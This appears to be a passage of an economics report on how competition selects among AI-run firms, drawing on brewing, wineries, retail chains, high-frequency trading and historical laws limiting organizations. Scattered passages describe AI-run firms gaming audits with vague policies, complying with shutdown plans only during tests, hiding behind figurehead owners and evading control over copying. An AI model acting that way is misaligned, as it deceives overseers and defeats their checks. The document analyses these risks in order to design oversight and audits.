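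Banks refuse service to many firms without a refund policy, so these firms have a hazard of 0.40 a year. Firms that pay the refunds have a hazard of 0.15. Firms that have a policy but ignore it keep the money, so their hazard is 0.10 if banks check only documents. If auditors also examine payments, and each year catch a tenth of these firms and force them to close, their hazard rises to 0.19.

| | At the start | After five years, documents checked | After five years, payments audited |
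|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy and follow it | 100 | 44 | 44 |
| Publish the policy and ignore it | 100 | 59 | 35 |
| Have no policy | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of firms with a policy | 67% | 93% | 91% |
| Share of policies that firms follow | 50% | 43% | 56% |

Honest firms become less common if banks check only documents, and more common if auditors examine payments. Nearly all firms end up publishing policies in both cases, so an assessor who counted policies would see almost no difference. In this example, auditors need to catch only about 6 percent of violators each year to remove the advantage of ignoring a policy.

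To tell the two effects apart, an assessor should compare what each firm promises with what it did, using records from before the firm knew about the audit. A random sample of 60 overcharges gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation at a firm that breaks its policy 5 percent of the time. Benedict proposes that autonomous organizations that hold assets or trade keep publicly auditable records. This would make such checks cheaper, but customers' accounts would need protection.

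The assessor can then track firms with the same published policy and see which close and which leave copies. If firms that follow the policy last longer or leave more copies than otherwise similar firms that don't, selection favors accountability. If having a policy improves survival but following it does not, selection favors the appearance of accountability.

A firm can pass this comparison by promising very little. A policy of making refunds "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, and an AI manager could learn to write every policy that way. The assessor also needs a measure that does not depend on the firm's own policies, such as the share of overcharged customers who got their money back within 30 days.

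## Predicting which existing organizations are displaced

An AI-run firm that has won approval still needs customers, most of whom already buy from other organizations. Carroll's 1985 theory of resource partitioning holds that small specialized firms open and survive more easily once a few large firms dominate a market. Human-run specialists might therefore do well in markets where AI-run firms have displaced the large human-run ones.

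### Large firms in the center and small ones at the edges

Generalist organizations serve a wide range of customers, and specialists serve a narrow range. Where large-scale production is cheaper, generalists compete hardest for the center of the market, which has the most customers. Singh and Lumsden explain that when there are many generalists, crowding pushes some toward the edges, where their size lets them beat the specialists. As generalists fail or merge, the remaining few settle in the center. They don't take over all the customers of the firms that disappeared, so specialists can serve the rest.

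Suppose the tastes of 1,000 beer drinkers lie along a line from 0 (the lightest beer) to 100 (the strongest). Their number peaks at 50 and falls steadily to zero at both ends. Two large brewers sell one beer each, at 35 and 65. Drinkers buy the nearer beer if it is within 20 points of their taste. Each customer brings in $10 a month after the cost of ingredients, and each beer costs $4,000 a month in plant and advertising. Each brewer therefore has 455 customers and makes $550 a month.

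The two brewers then merge. Two beers would earn the merged company at most $1,600 a month, wherever it placed them on the line. One beer at 50 reaches fewer drinkers but earns $2,400, so the company sells only that. A small brewer needs 45 customers to break even.

| | Two large brewers | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes the large brewers serve | 15 to 85 | 30 to 70 |
| Share of drinkers held by the largest brewer | 46% | 64% |
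| Drinkers left at the edges | 90 | 360 |
| Small brewers that can break even | 2 | 8 |

The gap at the edges exists because a second beer is expensive. If each beer cost $200 a month instead of $4,000, the merged company would earn the most by selling three, at 20, 50 and 80. These would cover every taste and leave no drinkers for the small brewers.

*Niche width and scale in organizational competition* (Carroll and Kovács, 2010) presents a computer model in which large organizations dominate if scale is the main advantage, and narrow ones multiply if the main advantage is a close fit to one position. Partitioning, in which the market splits between the two kinds, occurs only when both advantages are present.

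### Newspapers, breweries and wineries

Carroll first tested the theory on local newspapers in American metropolitan areas. As circulation became concentrated in a few general newspapers, general newspapers failed more often, while specialized ones, such as those for an ethnic group or a trade, failed less often. But the theory assumes that the market as a whole still has enough money. An organization gains little by filling a gap between competitors if nobody will pay for it, and many newspapers of both kinds lost income when advertising moved online.

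Brewing is the best-known case. The United States had only 43 brewing firms in 1983, and the management scholar Michael Porter had used the industry as a typical example of how large-scale production keeps newcomers out. By mid-2000 there were more than 1,400 firms, according to George (2002), and almost all the newcomers were small.

The law also changed as brewing became more concentrated. Congress legalized home brewing in 1978, which gave future brewers a way to learn, and states began to allow brewpubs in the 1980s. These changes help explain why small breweries opened when they did, though the dominance of large brewers may explain why they found customers.

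There were 9,578 craft breweries by 2025, but 481 closed that year, a closure rate of about 5 percent, according to Axios' *Craft beer's decline sets new records in 2025* (2026). With so many small brewers, crowding among them may now matter more than the space the large ones leave. Breweries that mainly sell through shops and bars seem more exposed than taprooms, which sell their beer on site. The number of microbreweries focused on distribution fell by 3 percent in the year to June 2025, while the number of taprooms fell by 1 percent (Brewers Association, *2025 Midyear Report*, 2025).

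Washington Beer Blog's *Craft Beer's Midyear Report* (2026) reports 9,344 breweries in June 2026, down 1.8 percent from 9,515 a year earlier. The Brewers Association had originally put the June 2025 figure at 9,269, so anyone who compared the two original announcements would conclude that the number of breweries had risen. Investigators tracking AI-run firms should therefore compare figures from the same edition of a dataset.

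Small brewers account for a much larger share of the industry's firms than of its sales. Craft beer made up 13.3 percent of American beer by volume in 2025, according to Beer Street Journal, and the average craft brewery produced only about 2,300 barrels.

American wine followed a similar course. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, reports that the number of wineries fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, then rose to 1,327 by 1990. Most of the later wineries were farm wineries, which make small amounts of wine from named grape varieties. Meanwhile, the four largest firms' share of capacity rose from 23 to 52 percent. By one estimate, a case of wine cost 59 percent less to make in a winery producing three million cases than in one producing 5,000.

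Swaminathan's analysis of foundings and deaths supported Carroll's theory. The sociologist Amos Hawley had expected losing generalists to move to the edges of the market and specialize, but Swaminathan found no record of a mass producer becoming a farm winery. Mass producers closed or sold out, and new firms filled the edges. Laws in several states limited the capacity of farm wineries, which made it harder for mass producers to convert. Even so, a general bookkeeping firm that loses its ordinary customers to AI-run rivals may not survive by specializing.

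### Why drinkers rejected craft-style beer from large brewers

Large brewers responded to the growth of craft beer by making their own versions. George reports that some were as good as the small brewers' beers and more consistent, but they did not stop the small brewers from spreading. In 2000 Carroll and Swaminathan attributed this to identity, arguing that many drinkers cared about buying from a small, independent producer as well as about taste. Pozner, DeSoucey and Sikavica (2015), in *Bottle Revolution*, recount their observation that contented drinkers looked "crestfallen" on learning that a mass producer had made their favorite specialty beer.

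These drinkers wanted authenticity as well as small size. Contract brewers sold specialty beer but rented equipment instead of owning a brewery, and AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?* describes them as a less authentic kind of microbrewer. Being seen as authentic can also limit growth. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan advised successful small brewers to be careful about expanding, because local drinkers' belief in their authenticity was a key part of their success.

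The barrier depends on what customers know and value. Drinkers in Hong Kong remembered home brewing for its uneven quality and poor hygiene, so small-scale production had little appeal for them. Small American airlines advertised their ties to large ones because those ties reassured passengers. Some drinkers also did not realize that a large brewer made the beer. According to *Craftwashing in the US Beer Industry* (2018), a 2014 company document cited data showing that 75 percent of consumers thought Shock Top, an Anheuser-Busch InBev brand, came from a small brewer. Sales of such beers later slowed.

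The barrier may also weaken as a product becomes popular. Pozner, DeSoucey and colleagues proposed that newer craft beer drinkers care more about the beer than about who makes it. *Watered Down* (2022), their paper, challenges the view that customers generally rate producers lower for violating norms of authenticity.

### Organic farming and the missing limit on size

Organic farming shows how specialists can lose their part of the market. Early organic farms were mostly small and sold to committed customers, often directly. During the farm crisis of the 1980s, conventional farms discovered that crops grown without pesticides fetched a higher price, and began growing them too. *Paradise Sold* (Sikavica and Pozner, 2013) traces the conventional farms' success to the definition of organic farming, which large farms could meet because it set no limit on a farm's size.

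Between 2002 and 2007, certified organic land increased by 123 percent and the number of certified operations by 55 percent, so the average operation grew by about 44 percent. Some small farmers have since given up certification, which they consider expensive and too lax, and now sell directly to customers who share their ideals. Sikavica and Pozner interpret this as the start of a new partition.

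Their explanation rests on a comparison with only two other movements, small-scale brewing and low-power radio. The product may matter too, since someone who buys organic food to avoid pesticides has less reason to care about the size of the farm. The wine industry provides some independent support for this explanation, because farm wineries suffered when mass producers could adopt a specialist identity while keeping their own.

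A "human-run" label for bookkeepers could fail in the same way. If it required only a human director, an AI-run firm could qualify by appointing a person who only signs its documents. To protect human-run firms, the label would have to specify which decisions people must make.

### How chain stores displaced independent shops

Chain stores show how quickly one organizational form can displace another. Their share of American retail sales rose from about 4 percent in 1919 to about 20 percent in 1929. The largest grocery chain, A&P, grew from about 4,600 stores in 1920 to about 15,700 in 1930. It bought in bulk and charged less than most independent grocers could.

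Independent shopkeepers had political support in every town, and they used it against the chain stores. More than half of the states passed taxes on chain stores, many with a higher rate per store for larger chains. In 1936 Congress restricted the discounts that suppliers could give to large buyers. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who had sponsored that law, then proposed a federal tax that would have cost A&P many times its profits. A&P accepted labor unions, organized labor opposed the bill, and Congress never passed it.

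Chains still had only about a fifth of retail sales in 1939. The taxes, the Depression and the independents' response may all have slowed their growth. Many independents had joined buying groups that obtained similar discounts, so they survived by becoming more like chains. Taxes on each store also gave chains a reason to replace several small shops with one supermarket. By the end of 1941, A&P had fewer than half as many stores as in 1930.

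Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labor productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive stores opening and less productive ones closing. National chains opened many of the new stores, and many of those that closed were single-store businesses.

A forecast based on the 1920s alone would have greatly overestimated the chains' share in 1939. Early growth could be equally misleading for AI-run firms, because the owners and workers they displace can also vote. A&P gained an important ally by accepting unions. A firm with almost no employees could not do this, so it would have to rely on customers who liked its prices for political support.

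### Three predictions for AI-run firms

AI-run firms might take over the center of the market first. Some of their costs, such as complying with regulations or adapting a model to tax law, are the same for 50 customers as for 5,000, which favors large firms. Human-run generalist bookkeeping firms would then close, while human-run specialists would find more customers at the edges of the market.

The low cost of founding an AI-run firm suggests the opposite order. The AI-run bookkeeper described earlier needed only three client shops to be worth keeping open, so it could serve trades too small to support a human specialist. Such firms would fill the edges of the market, while large human-run firms would keep the center because of their scale and reputation.

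A few AI-run firms could also take both the generalist and specialist markets. *Organizational processes of resource partitioning* (Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, 2002) discusses four things that can separate specialists from generalists: their position in the market, customized service, customers' dislike of mass production, and the status that comes from buying something unusual. AI threatens the first two because it could make tailoring a service almost free. A large AI-run bookkeeper could then offer a different version of its service to every trade.

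Human-run specialists would then depend on customers who want a person to do the work. If the drinkers in the example were shops choosing a bookkeeper, and a third of those at the edges insisted on a human-run firm, the number of small human-run firms that could break even would fall from eight to two. Nobody knows the real proportion. Some shop owners might value a human bookkeeper as drinkers value a small brewery, while others might associate human bookkeepers mainly with mistakes.

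| | AI-run firms take the center | AI-run firms fill the edges | AI-run firms take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales held by the largest firms | Rises | Stays level or falls | Rises |
| New AI-run firms | Aim at typical customers | Many small firms in narrow trades | A few firms with many versions |
| Closures of human-run firms | Mostly generalists | Mostly specialists | Both |
| New human-run specialists | More | Fewer | Fewer |

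An investigator deciding between these predictions needs to know each firm's sales, range of customers, and opening and closing dates, and whether people or AI systems run it. Conversions to AI management need a separate record, because human management can disappear from a market even if no firm closes. Skyfall's businesses, for example, became AI-run without closing. It would also help to compare towns or trades where AI-run firms have gained a large share with similar ones where they have not.

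The investigator should also measure how much customers care who runs a firm. A bookkeeping firm could send the same offer to a random sample of shops and state prominently in half of the letters that an AI system runs the firm. A large difference in reply rates between the two halves would indicate an identity barrier. The firm should then check whether customers who accepted stay after several months of good service, since familiarity may weaken the barrier.

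Today's AI-run businesses are not enough to settle which existing organizations will be displaced. Nearly all are small, but more because of the experiments' budgets than because of the market. Early results could also mislead. In 1967, after almost three decades of decline, small American wineries seemed to be disappearing, but their numbers quadrupled over the next 23 years.

### How much of the economy would be under selection

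Displacement determines how much of the economy selection among AI-run firms can affect, but the number of firms matters as well as their sales. Suppose AI-run firms took the position that craft brewers have in American beer. If 5 percent of them closed each year, selection could act through about 480 closures annually, but only among firms that make 13 percent of the industry's sales.

If AI-run firms took the center of the market instead, only 40 of them might make 87 percent of sales. About two would close each year, too few to change the population quickly or for an investigator to learn much from. Selection would then work mainly through shifts in market share and through owners' choices of which branches or software versions to copy within a firm, neither of which a count of closures would measure.

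## Testing the method on high-frequency trading firms

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell shares, futures and other assets within fractions of a second, mostly with their own money. They have competed for more than twenty years, and regulators hold detailed records of their trades, so they are a better test of the method than today's AI-run businesses.

### What the software decides

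Many of these firms are market makers, which continuously offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. A firm that buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.01 earns a cent on each pair of trades, but loses money if the price falls before it can sell. Firms also look for prices that are briefly inconsistent with each other. For example, when the price of a stock-index future jumps, the shares in that index may be too cheap for a moment.

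The software chooses the price, size and timing of each order, where to send it and when to cancel it. People choose the strategies and markets, write the software, set limits on losses, hire staff and raise money. Software therefore makes nearly all the individual decisions, but people have the final say in most types of decision, so these firms are not AI-run under the rule proposed earlier.

### Entries, exits and mergers

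Nobody has a complete list of high-frequency trading firms, because most are private and some trade only through brokers. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) used unusually good data from Sweden's financial regulator, which covered every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014 and identified the traders. The paper found 25 firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders and studied the 16 that traded at least 10 million kronor a day on 50 or more days.

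The nine excluded firms made up only 0.13 percent of the group's trading volume, so leaving them out hardly affects a study of profits. But they were more than a third of the firms, and a study of survival would need to include them.

In the first month after a firm began trading a stock, it had about a 1.4 percent chance each day of leaving that stock permanently. At that rate, 26 percent would leave within 21 trading days. Newcomers also reacted more slowly than established firms and earned less, by 1,900 kronor a day per stock in the first month, 3,050 in the second and 780 in the third. Steady learning would not explain the wider gap in the second month, and the narrower gap in the third may be partly due to weak entrants leaving.

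A firm that abandons one stock can keep trading the other 24, so these exits are not deaths. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko also found, in an earlier study of American stock-index futures, that new entrants were more likely to underperform and leave.

Baron and colleagues did not count the two mergers in their sample as exits. In a study of firm exits, that would be a serious omission, because mergers removed many well-known firms. Virtu merged with Madison Tyler in 2011. DRW bought Chopper Trading in 2015 and RGM Advisors in 2017, and Hudson River Trading bought Sun Trading in 2018. New firms also opened, including Virtu in 2008 and XTX Markets in 2015. But we can't estimate a hazard rate from a list of famous deals without knowing how many firms were at risk.

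### Being faster than the others

Baron and colleagues measured how quickly each firm could place a new order after another trader accepted one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The researchers also estimated how a firm's revenue depended on its speed rank, after allowing for differences in how firms traded.

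| Speed rank in a given month | Estimated revenue a day, in kronor |
|---|---|
| Fastest | 50,984 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| All others | 10,894 |

Once the estimate included a firm's rank by speed, its reaction time made no significant difference. A firm that halves its reaction time therefore gains little if its rivals do the same. Fast firms earned more because they captured more trades, and there was no consistent sign that they earned more per krona traded.

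Skill might make firms both fast and profitable, even if speed itself doesn't raise revenue. To check this, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. This is evidence that speed itself raises revenue, though seven firms are a small sample.

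Rank matters because an exchange handles messages one at a time. Suppose a firm is offering a share at $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.02. Rivals rush to buy at the old price while the firm rushes to cancel its offer. The first message to arrive succeeds, and the others fail even if they arrive only a millionth of a second later.

Ordinary trading data show who won such a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identified the losers from London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the hundred largest British stocks had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about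 a fifth of trading volume.

Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all race wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount a price can move), but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year in total.

Those six firms dominated the races, but slower firms may have stayed in business by making money in other ways. Only about half of the firms in the Swedish study reacted at close to the fastest speeds. Revenue was still about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had shared it all, and this did not change significantly in five years, although new firms entered. Success also tended to last. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next.

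The race for speed can be costly even for a leading firm. Between 2009 and 2012, Getco, a large Chicago market maker, roughly doubled its spending on communications and data processing, from $43 million to $91 million. Its trading revenue fell from $955 million to $527 million, so this spending rose from 4.5 to 17.2 percent of revenue. Getco's trading profit margin dropped from 60 to 38 percent. These figures seem at odds with Baron and colleagues' conclusion, based on company filings, that fixed costs showed no clear trend within firms.

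### How Knight Capital died

Knight Capital was a large American market maker that also handled orders from small investors. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Knight had just updated SMARS, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman), a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count and had never retested the function.

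According to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), Knight's systems sent staff dozens of error messages before trading began, but staff ignored them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Staff did not know the cause, and they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function then started on those servers too.

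Knight had been trying to fill 212 small orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks, according to Courthouse News, and had sold billions of dollars' worth of shares it did not own in the others.

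The loss left Knight close to bankruptcy. Five days later, a group of investors that included Getco put in $400 million in return for most of the company. Knight and Getco merged in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. Virtu bought KCG four years later for about $1.4 billion, even though KCG had more trading revenue in 2015, at $1.18 billion to Virtu's $758 million.

Under the rule for recording deaths, Knight survived its August 2012 error because it kept its accounts, its customers and control of its own decisions. It died in July 2013, when it merged with Getco and stopped making decisions separately. A dataset that recorded only the type of exit would list the merger but omit the error that led to it eleven months earlier. Investigators should therefore record what first endangered a firm as well as how it ended.

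Knight's loss also shows that a record of ordinary trading can badly understate the risk of failure. The earlier formula for running out of cash leaves out sudden losses like this one. Virtu reported one losing day in 1,238. If its daily gains followed a bell curve, the average gain would be about 3.15 times the standard deviation. For a firm with that record and a reserve of one average day's gain, the formula gives about a two-in-a-billion chance of ever failing.

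### Who selects these firms and what they copy

Exchanges help decide which firms do well, because they handle orders by time of arrival and sell faster connections. If an exchange collected orders for a fraction of a second and matched them together, being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races to trade first would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. Brokers also select among trading firms when they choose where to send small investors' orders, and lenders do so when they set credit limits.

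Regulators select for firms that someone can stop. Knight Capital paid $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring firms with direct market access to control the risks (SEC, 2013). After the settlement, WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* listed safeguards for other firms to consider, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. This pressure works against the self-preservation that people fear in AI-run firms.

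Trading firms pass on their traits when employees leave, but secrecy and non-compete agreements limit this. In 2024 the New York trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, alleging that the traders had taken a valuable options strategy. Jane Street said its own profits from the strategy had fallen after they left. The two sides settled.

Experience at a successful firm doesn't guarantee that a founder's own firm will succeed. Sam Bankman-Fried worked at Jane Street before founding the trading firm Alameda Research, which collapsed in 2022 along with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

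### Whether selection acts on strategies or firms

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer proposed in the late 1990s that trading strategies are like species, with the money invested in each as its population. A strategy's earnings depend on how much money already follows it. Suppose trading on stale prices in a group of stocks brings in a total of $100,000 a month, and each firm needs a fast connection that costs $12,000 a month. One firm alone would make $88,000 a month, but ten equally successful firms would each lose $2,000.

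In 2021 Farmer, Maarten Scholl and Anisoara Calinescu modeled a market of investors who buy shares that look cheap, traders who follow trends, and traders who act more or less at random. Each strategy's average return depended strongly on how much wealth was invested in each of the three. Because luck made it hard to tell which strategy was better, the market spent long periods far from efficiency. A few profitable years are therefore weak evidence that a strategy will last.

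Strategies can gain or lose capital while the list of firms stays the same. Suppose a firm has $60 million in racing and $40 million in market making. Racing loses 20 percent and market making gains 30 percent, leaving $48 million in racing and $52 million in market making. The firm still has $100 million, and a count of firms would show no change, but racing has fallen from 60 to 48 percent of its capital. If the firm's managers then move another $20 million from racing to market making, racing's share falls to 28 percent.

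But some traits belong to the whole firm rather than to one strategy. Baron and colleagues found that the five fastest firms did better both when they acted on new information and when they made markets, so speed helped more than one strategy. Cash reserves protect every strategy a firm uses, and Knight's faulty router endangered all of Knight's strategies.

Which unit to study therefore depends on the trait. An investigator should track the money in each strategy to explain the spread of racing, and track firms to explain the spread of reserves or emergency controls. Trading firms rarely publish profits by strategy, so outsiders can usually track only firms.

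### Growth and reserves since 2025

The largest firms have grown far larger than those in the Swedish study. Sen (2026) reported 2025 revenue for three of them, and Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) put the total for all non-bank trading firms at $114 billion.

| | Trading revenue in 2025 | Share of the non-bank total |
|---|---|---|
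| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | 35% |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | 11% |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | 11% |
| All others | about $50 billion | 44% |

The shares are approximate because the figures come from different sources. Non-bank revenue rose 45 percent in 2025, compared with 13 percent for banks, which still earned more than twice as much. The three leaders made about $27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Citadel Securities made more than $15 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), which was more than it made in all of 2025. But it made only $3.4 billion in the third quarter, well below its average of at least $5.8 billion a quarter in the first half.

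Much of this growth came from activities other than high-frequency trading. Market making brought in only $30.2 billion of the 2025 total, and most of the rest came from firms trading and investing their own capital. Jane Street, for example, gained from its stakes in private companies such as Anthropic. A researcher who treated all this revenue as evidence for fast trading would wrongly credit it with gains from these other activities.

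Jane Street's expansion also exposed it to a new kind of loss. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in about ten years, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*. The causes included its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI stocks, and its holdings of Asian shares. 华尔街见闻 put its revenue for the year so far at more than $40 billion, even after the loss. 财联社's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026) gives that figure for the previous twelve months, which fits better with first-quarter revenue of $16.1 billion.

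The loss was more than thirty times Knight's, yet Jane Street stayed in business. Sen notes that the firm has taken no outside capital, and that its capital structure lets it hold large positions until they pay off. This fits the earlier argument that retained cash protects a firm. But one surviving firm is not enough evidence that competition favors large reserves, especially since past success allowed Jane Street to build them.

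Law also complicates any conclusion about reserves. American securities dealers must hold a minimum amount of liquid capital, and those that fall short must raise more money or stop trading. Dealers are therefore well funded partly because of this rule. AI-run bookkeepers face no such rule, so comparing them with trading firms could make the bookkeepers look safer than they are.

Trading firms also pay out much of what they earn. Virtu has paid regular dividends since it listed its shares in 2015. Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026), or about 24 percent of its trading revenue. Trading firms may be a poor guide to how fast AI-run firms could build up cash, because AI-run firms have almost no staff to pay.

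People also kept redesigning the trading systems. In the Swedish data, the average reaction time of the five fastest firms fell from more than 1,280 microseconds to nearly the leader's. The group's membership could change, but much of the improvement followed new equipment at the exchange and at the firms. That part was adaptation by existing firms, so a researcher who attributed the whole improvement to the closure of slow firms would greatly overstate selection.

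None of these studies measured whether trading firms resist being closed. Knight's software was hard to stop, which nearly bankrupted the firm because it had to pay for every bad trade. An AI-run bookkeeper that kept charging customers after they canceled would make money from the same fault, at least until the customers or a regulator noticed.

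## Using law to limit how long organizations last and what they accumulate

An assessor who finds that competition favors self-perpetuating AI-run firms can recommend laws that limit how many firms open, how easily they are copied, how much wealth they keep, and how long they last. Governments have already placed such limits on monasteries, corporations, foundations, public agencies and banks, with mixed results.

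### Monasteries that never died

In medieval England, a landholder's heir had to pay the landholder's lord before inheriting. A monastery never died, so land given to it stopped producing these payments. In 1279 Edward I banned such gifts in a statute against mortmain, or "dead hand". If a monastery took land anyway, the land's immediate lord could seize it within a year. After that the right passed to the next lord up, and eventually to the king. The lords who lost payments therefore had a reason to enforce the law.

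The Crown undermined the ban by selling licenses to break it. Monasteries also evaded it. Thorney Abbey in Cambridgeshire did so scores of times before 1348, although most of the land it gained in those years came in other ways. Some religious houses had friendly outsiders hold land in their own names and pass on the income. According to a nineteenth-century Encyclopaedia Britannica article, a statute of Richard II closed this gap by extending the ban to land held for a religious house's benefit.

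Firms could evade a law requiring every AI-run firm to have a liable human in the same way, by paying someone to lend their name. One solution, based on the remedy from Richard II's reign, is to apply the law to whoever controls the firm and benefits from it, regardless of whose name is on the register.

### Corporations with an end date

New York's 1811 law for manufacturers limited a corporation's life to 20 years and its capital to $100,000. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt 2017) examines the laws of 27 states and territories as of 1860. Among the laws that limited a corporation's life, the average limit was 39.5 years. Hilt gives the share of laws with such a limit as 24 percent, but this is probably a misprint, because the regional figures imply 20 of the 27, or 74 percent. Capital was capped in 41 percent of the laws. A third of the laws also dissolved any corporation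 that failed to start business within two years, a rule that would remove many empty companies today.

Businesses sometimes continued after their charters expired. The Second Bank of the United States lost its federal charter in 1836, obtained one from Pennsylvania and continued operating until it failed in 1841.

The limits held partly because companies could not easily escape them. Hilt explains that states discriminated against corporations chartered elsewhere, so a canal or railroad company that crossed state lines usually incorporated in each state. Once companies could incorporate in one state and trade in all of them, strict states risked losing registrations to lenient ones. Corporations can now normally exist indefinitely.

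A 20-year charter would not affect most ordinary firms, because only 11 percent survive that long at the hazard of 0.11 a year used in the earlier example of founding rates. A five-year charter would affect 58 percent of them. But an AI-run firm could grow very large in five years, so an end date late enough not to affect most ordinary firms may come too late to limit an AI-run firm's wealth.

### Foundations that must spend

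Since 1969 American private foundations have had to spend a minimum amount each year, now about 5 percent of their investment assets. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall. The rule moves money out of foundations but does not stop them from lasting or growing. A foundation that earns 7 percent and spends 5 percent still grows by about 2 percent a year. Reasonable administrative costs count toward the minimum, and so do gifts to donor-advised funds, accounts that can hold money for years before it reaches a working charity.

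Suppose the same rule applied to the AI-run bookkeeping firm with $24,000 in cash and an average gain of $1,000 a month. The firm's chance of running out of money while building up its reserve would rise only from 5 to about 6 percent. Its cash would stop growing at around $240,000, when the yearly payout equaled its yearly gain. A percentage rule therefore limits accumulation without shortening a firm's life much. A fixed ceiling on cash would shorten it far more, as the earlier calculations showed.

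American tax law already discourages ordinary corporations from hoarding profits. It imposes a 20 percent tax on profits that a corporation keeps beyond the reasonable needs of its business so that its shareholders can avoid tax. The first $250,000 of accumulated profit is generally exempt ($150,000 for accounting firms), and companies under common control share one exemption, so an owner can't get more exemptions by splitting a firm. The "reasonable needs" test is the weak point, because an AI manager could quickly write an expansion plan to justify almost any reserve.

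### Agencies that expire and banks that plan for failure

In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, under which agencies close on a set date unless legislators renew them. More than 30 states passed similar laws within a few years, though several later dropped theirs. Texas has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977, but most agencies survive their reviews. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their session without renewing the board that licenses doctors, and the governor had to call them back. Officials might be just as reluctant to let an AI-run bookkeeping firm expire if it serves 3,000 shops.

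Since 2010, the largest American banks have had to file plans for an orderly closure through bankruptcy. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks. They later barred Wells Fargo from opening foreign banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it had fixed its plan. A plan may still go unused in a crisis. The Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse in 2023 but arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead.

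An AI-run firm's written plan is worth little unless someone tests it. An inspector could test it by ordering the firm to stop trading for a day, return a sample of customers' money and hand over its records. The table lists precedents for this and other possible rules.

| Rule for AI-run firms | Quantity it changes | Closest precedent | Likely escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Founding | Mortmain licenses | Register abroad |
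| Liable human | Founding and death | Richard II's statute on nominal holders | Hire a figurehead |
| Approval of each copy | Copying | Charters granted one at a time | Call the copy a branch |
| Compulsory payouts | Retained wealth | Foundation spending rule | Pay a related firm |
| Expiring charter | Death | Early corporate charters, sunset laws | Refound under a new name |
| Tested shutdown plan | Death | Bank wind-down plans | Comply only during tests |

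### Central control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the most sweeping proposal. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that imperfect control favors the systems that evade it.

Müller and colleagues, in their July reply to Boudry, defend immediate regulation with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early, but it does not show that absolute control is cost-effective. Rana and Singh propose narrower limits that an inspector could check. Their rules would bar AI systems from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require each variant to carry a signature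 that its developer could revoke.

American states once controlled the creation of corporations about as closely as Müller and colleagues want to control the copying of AI systems. Before general incorporation laws, founders needed a separate act of the legislature for each company. This was slow and expensive, and it encouraged corruption. It also did not always limit the number of corporations. Hilt found that by 1840, the states that would still have no general law in 1860 had granted more than twice as many charters per person as the other states. Requiring approval to copy AI systems would likewise limit copying only if officials were willing to refuse.

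Governments would also struggle to control the copying of software that anyone can download. Controlling the copying of firms is more practical, because a copied firm needs a bank account and customers before it can trade. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports that Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut off companies that have no accountable human. A bank could likewise refuse an account to any copy that a named person had not approved.

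### Bills in Delaware and Argentina

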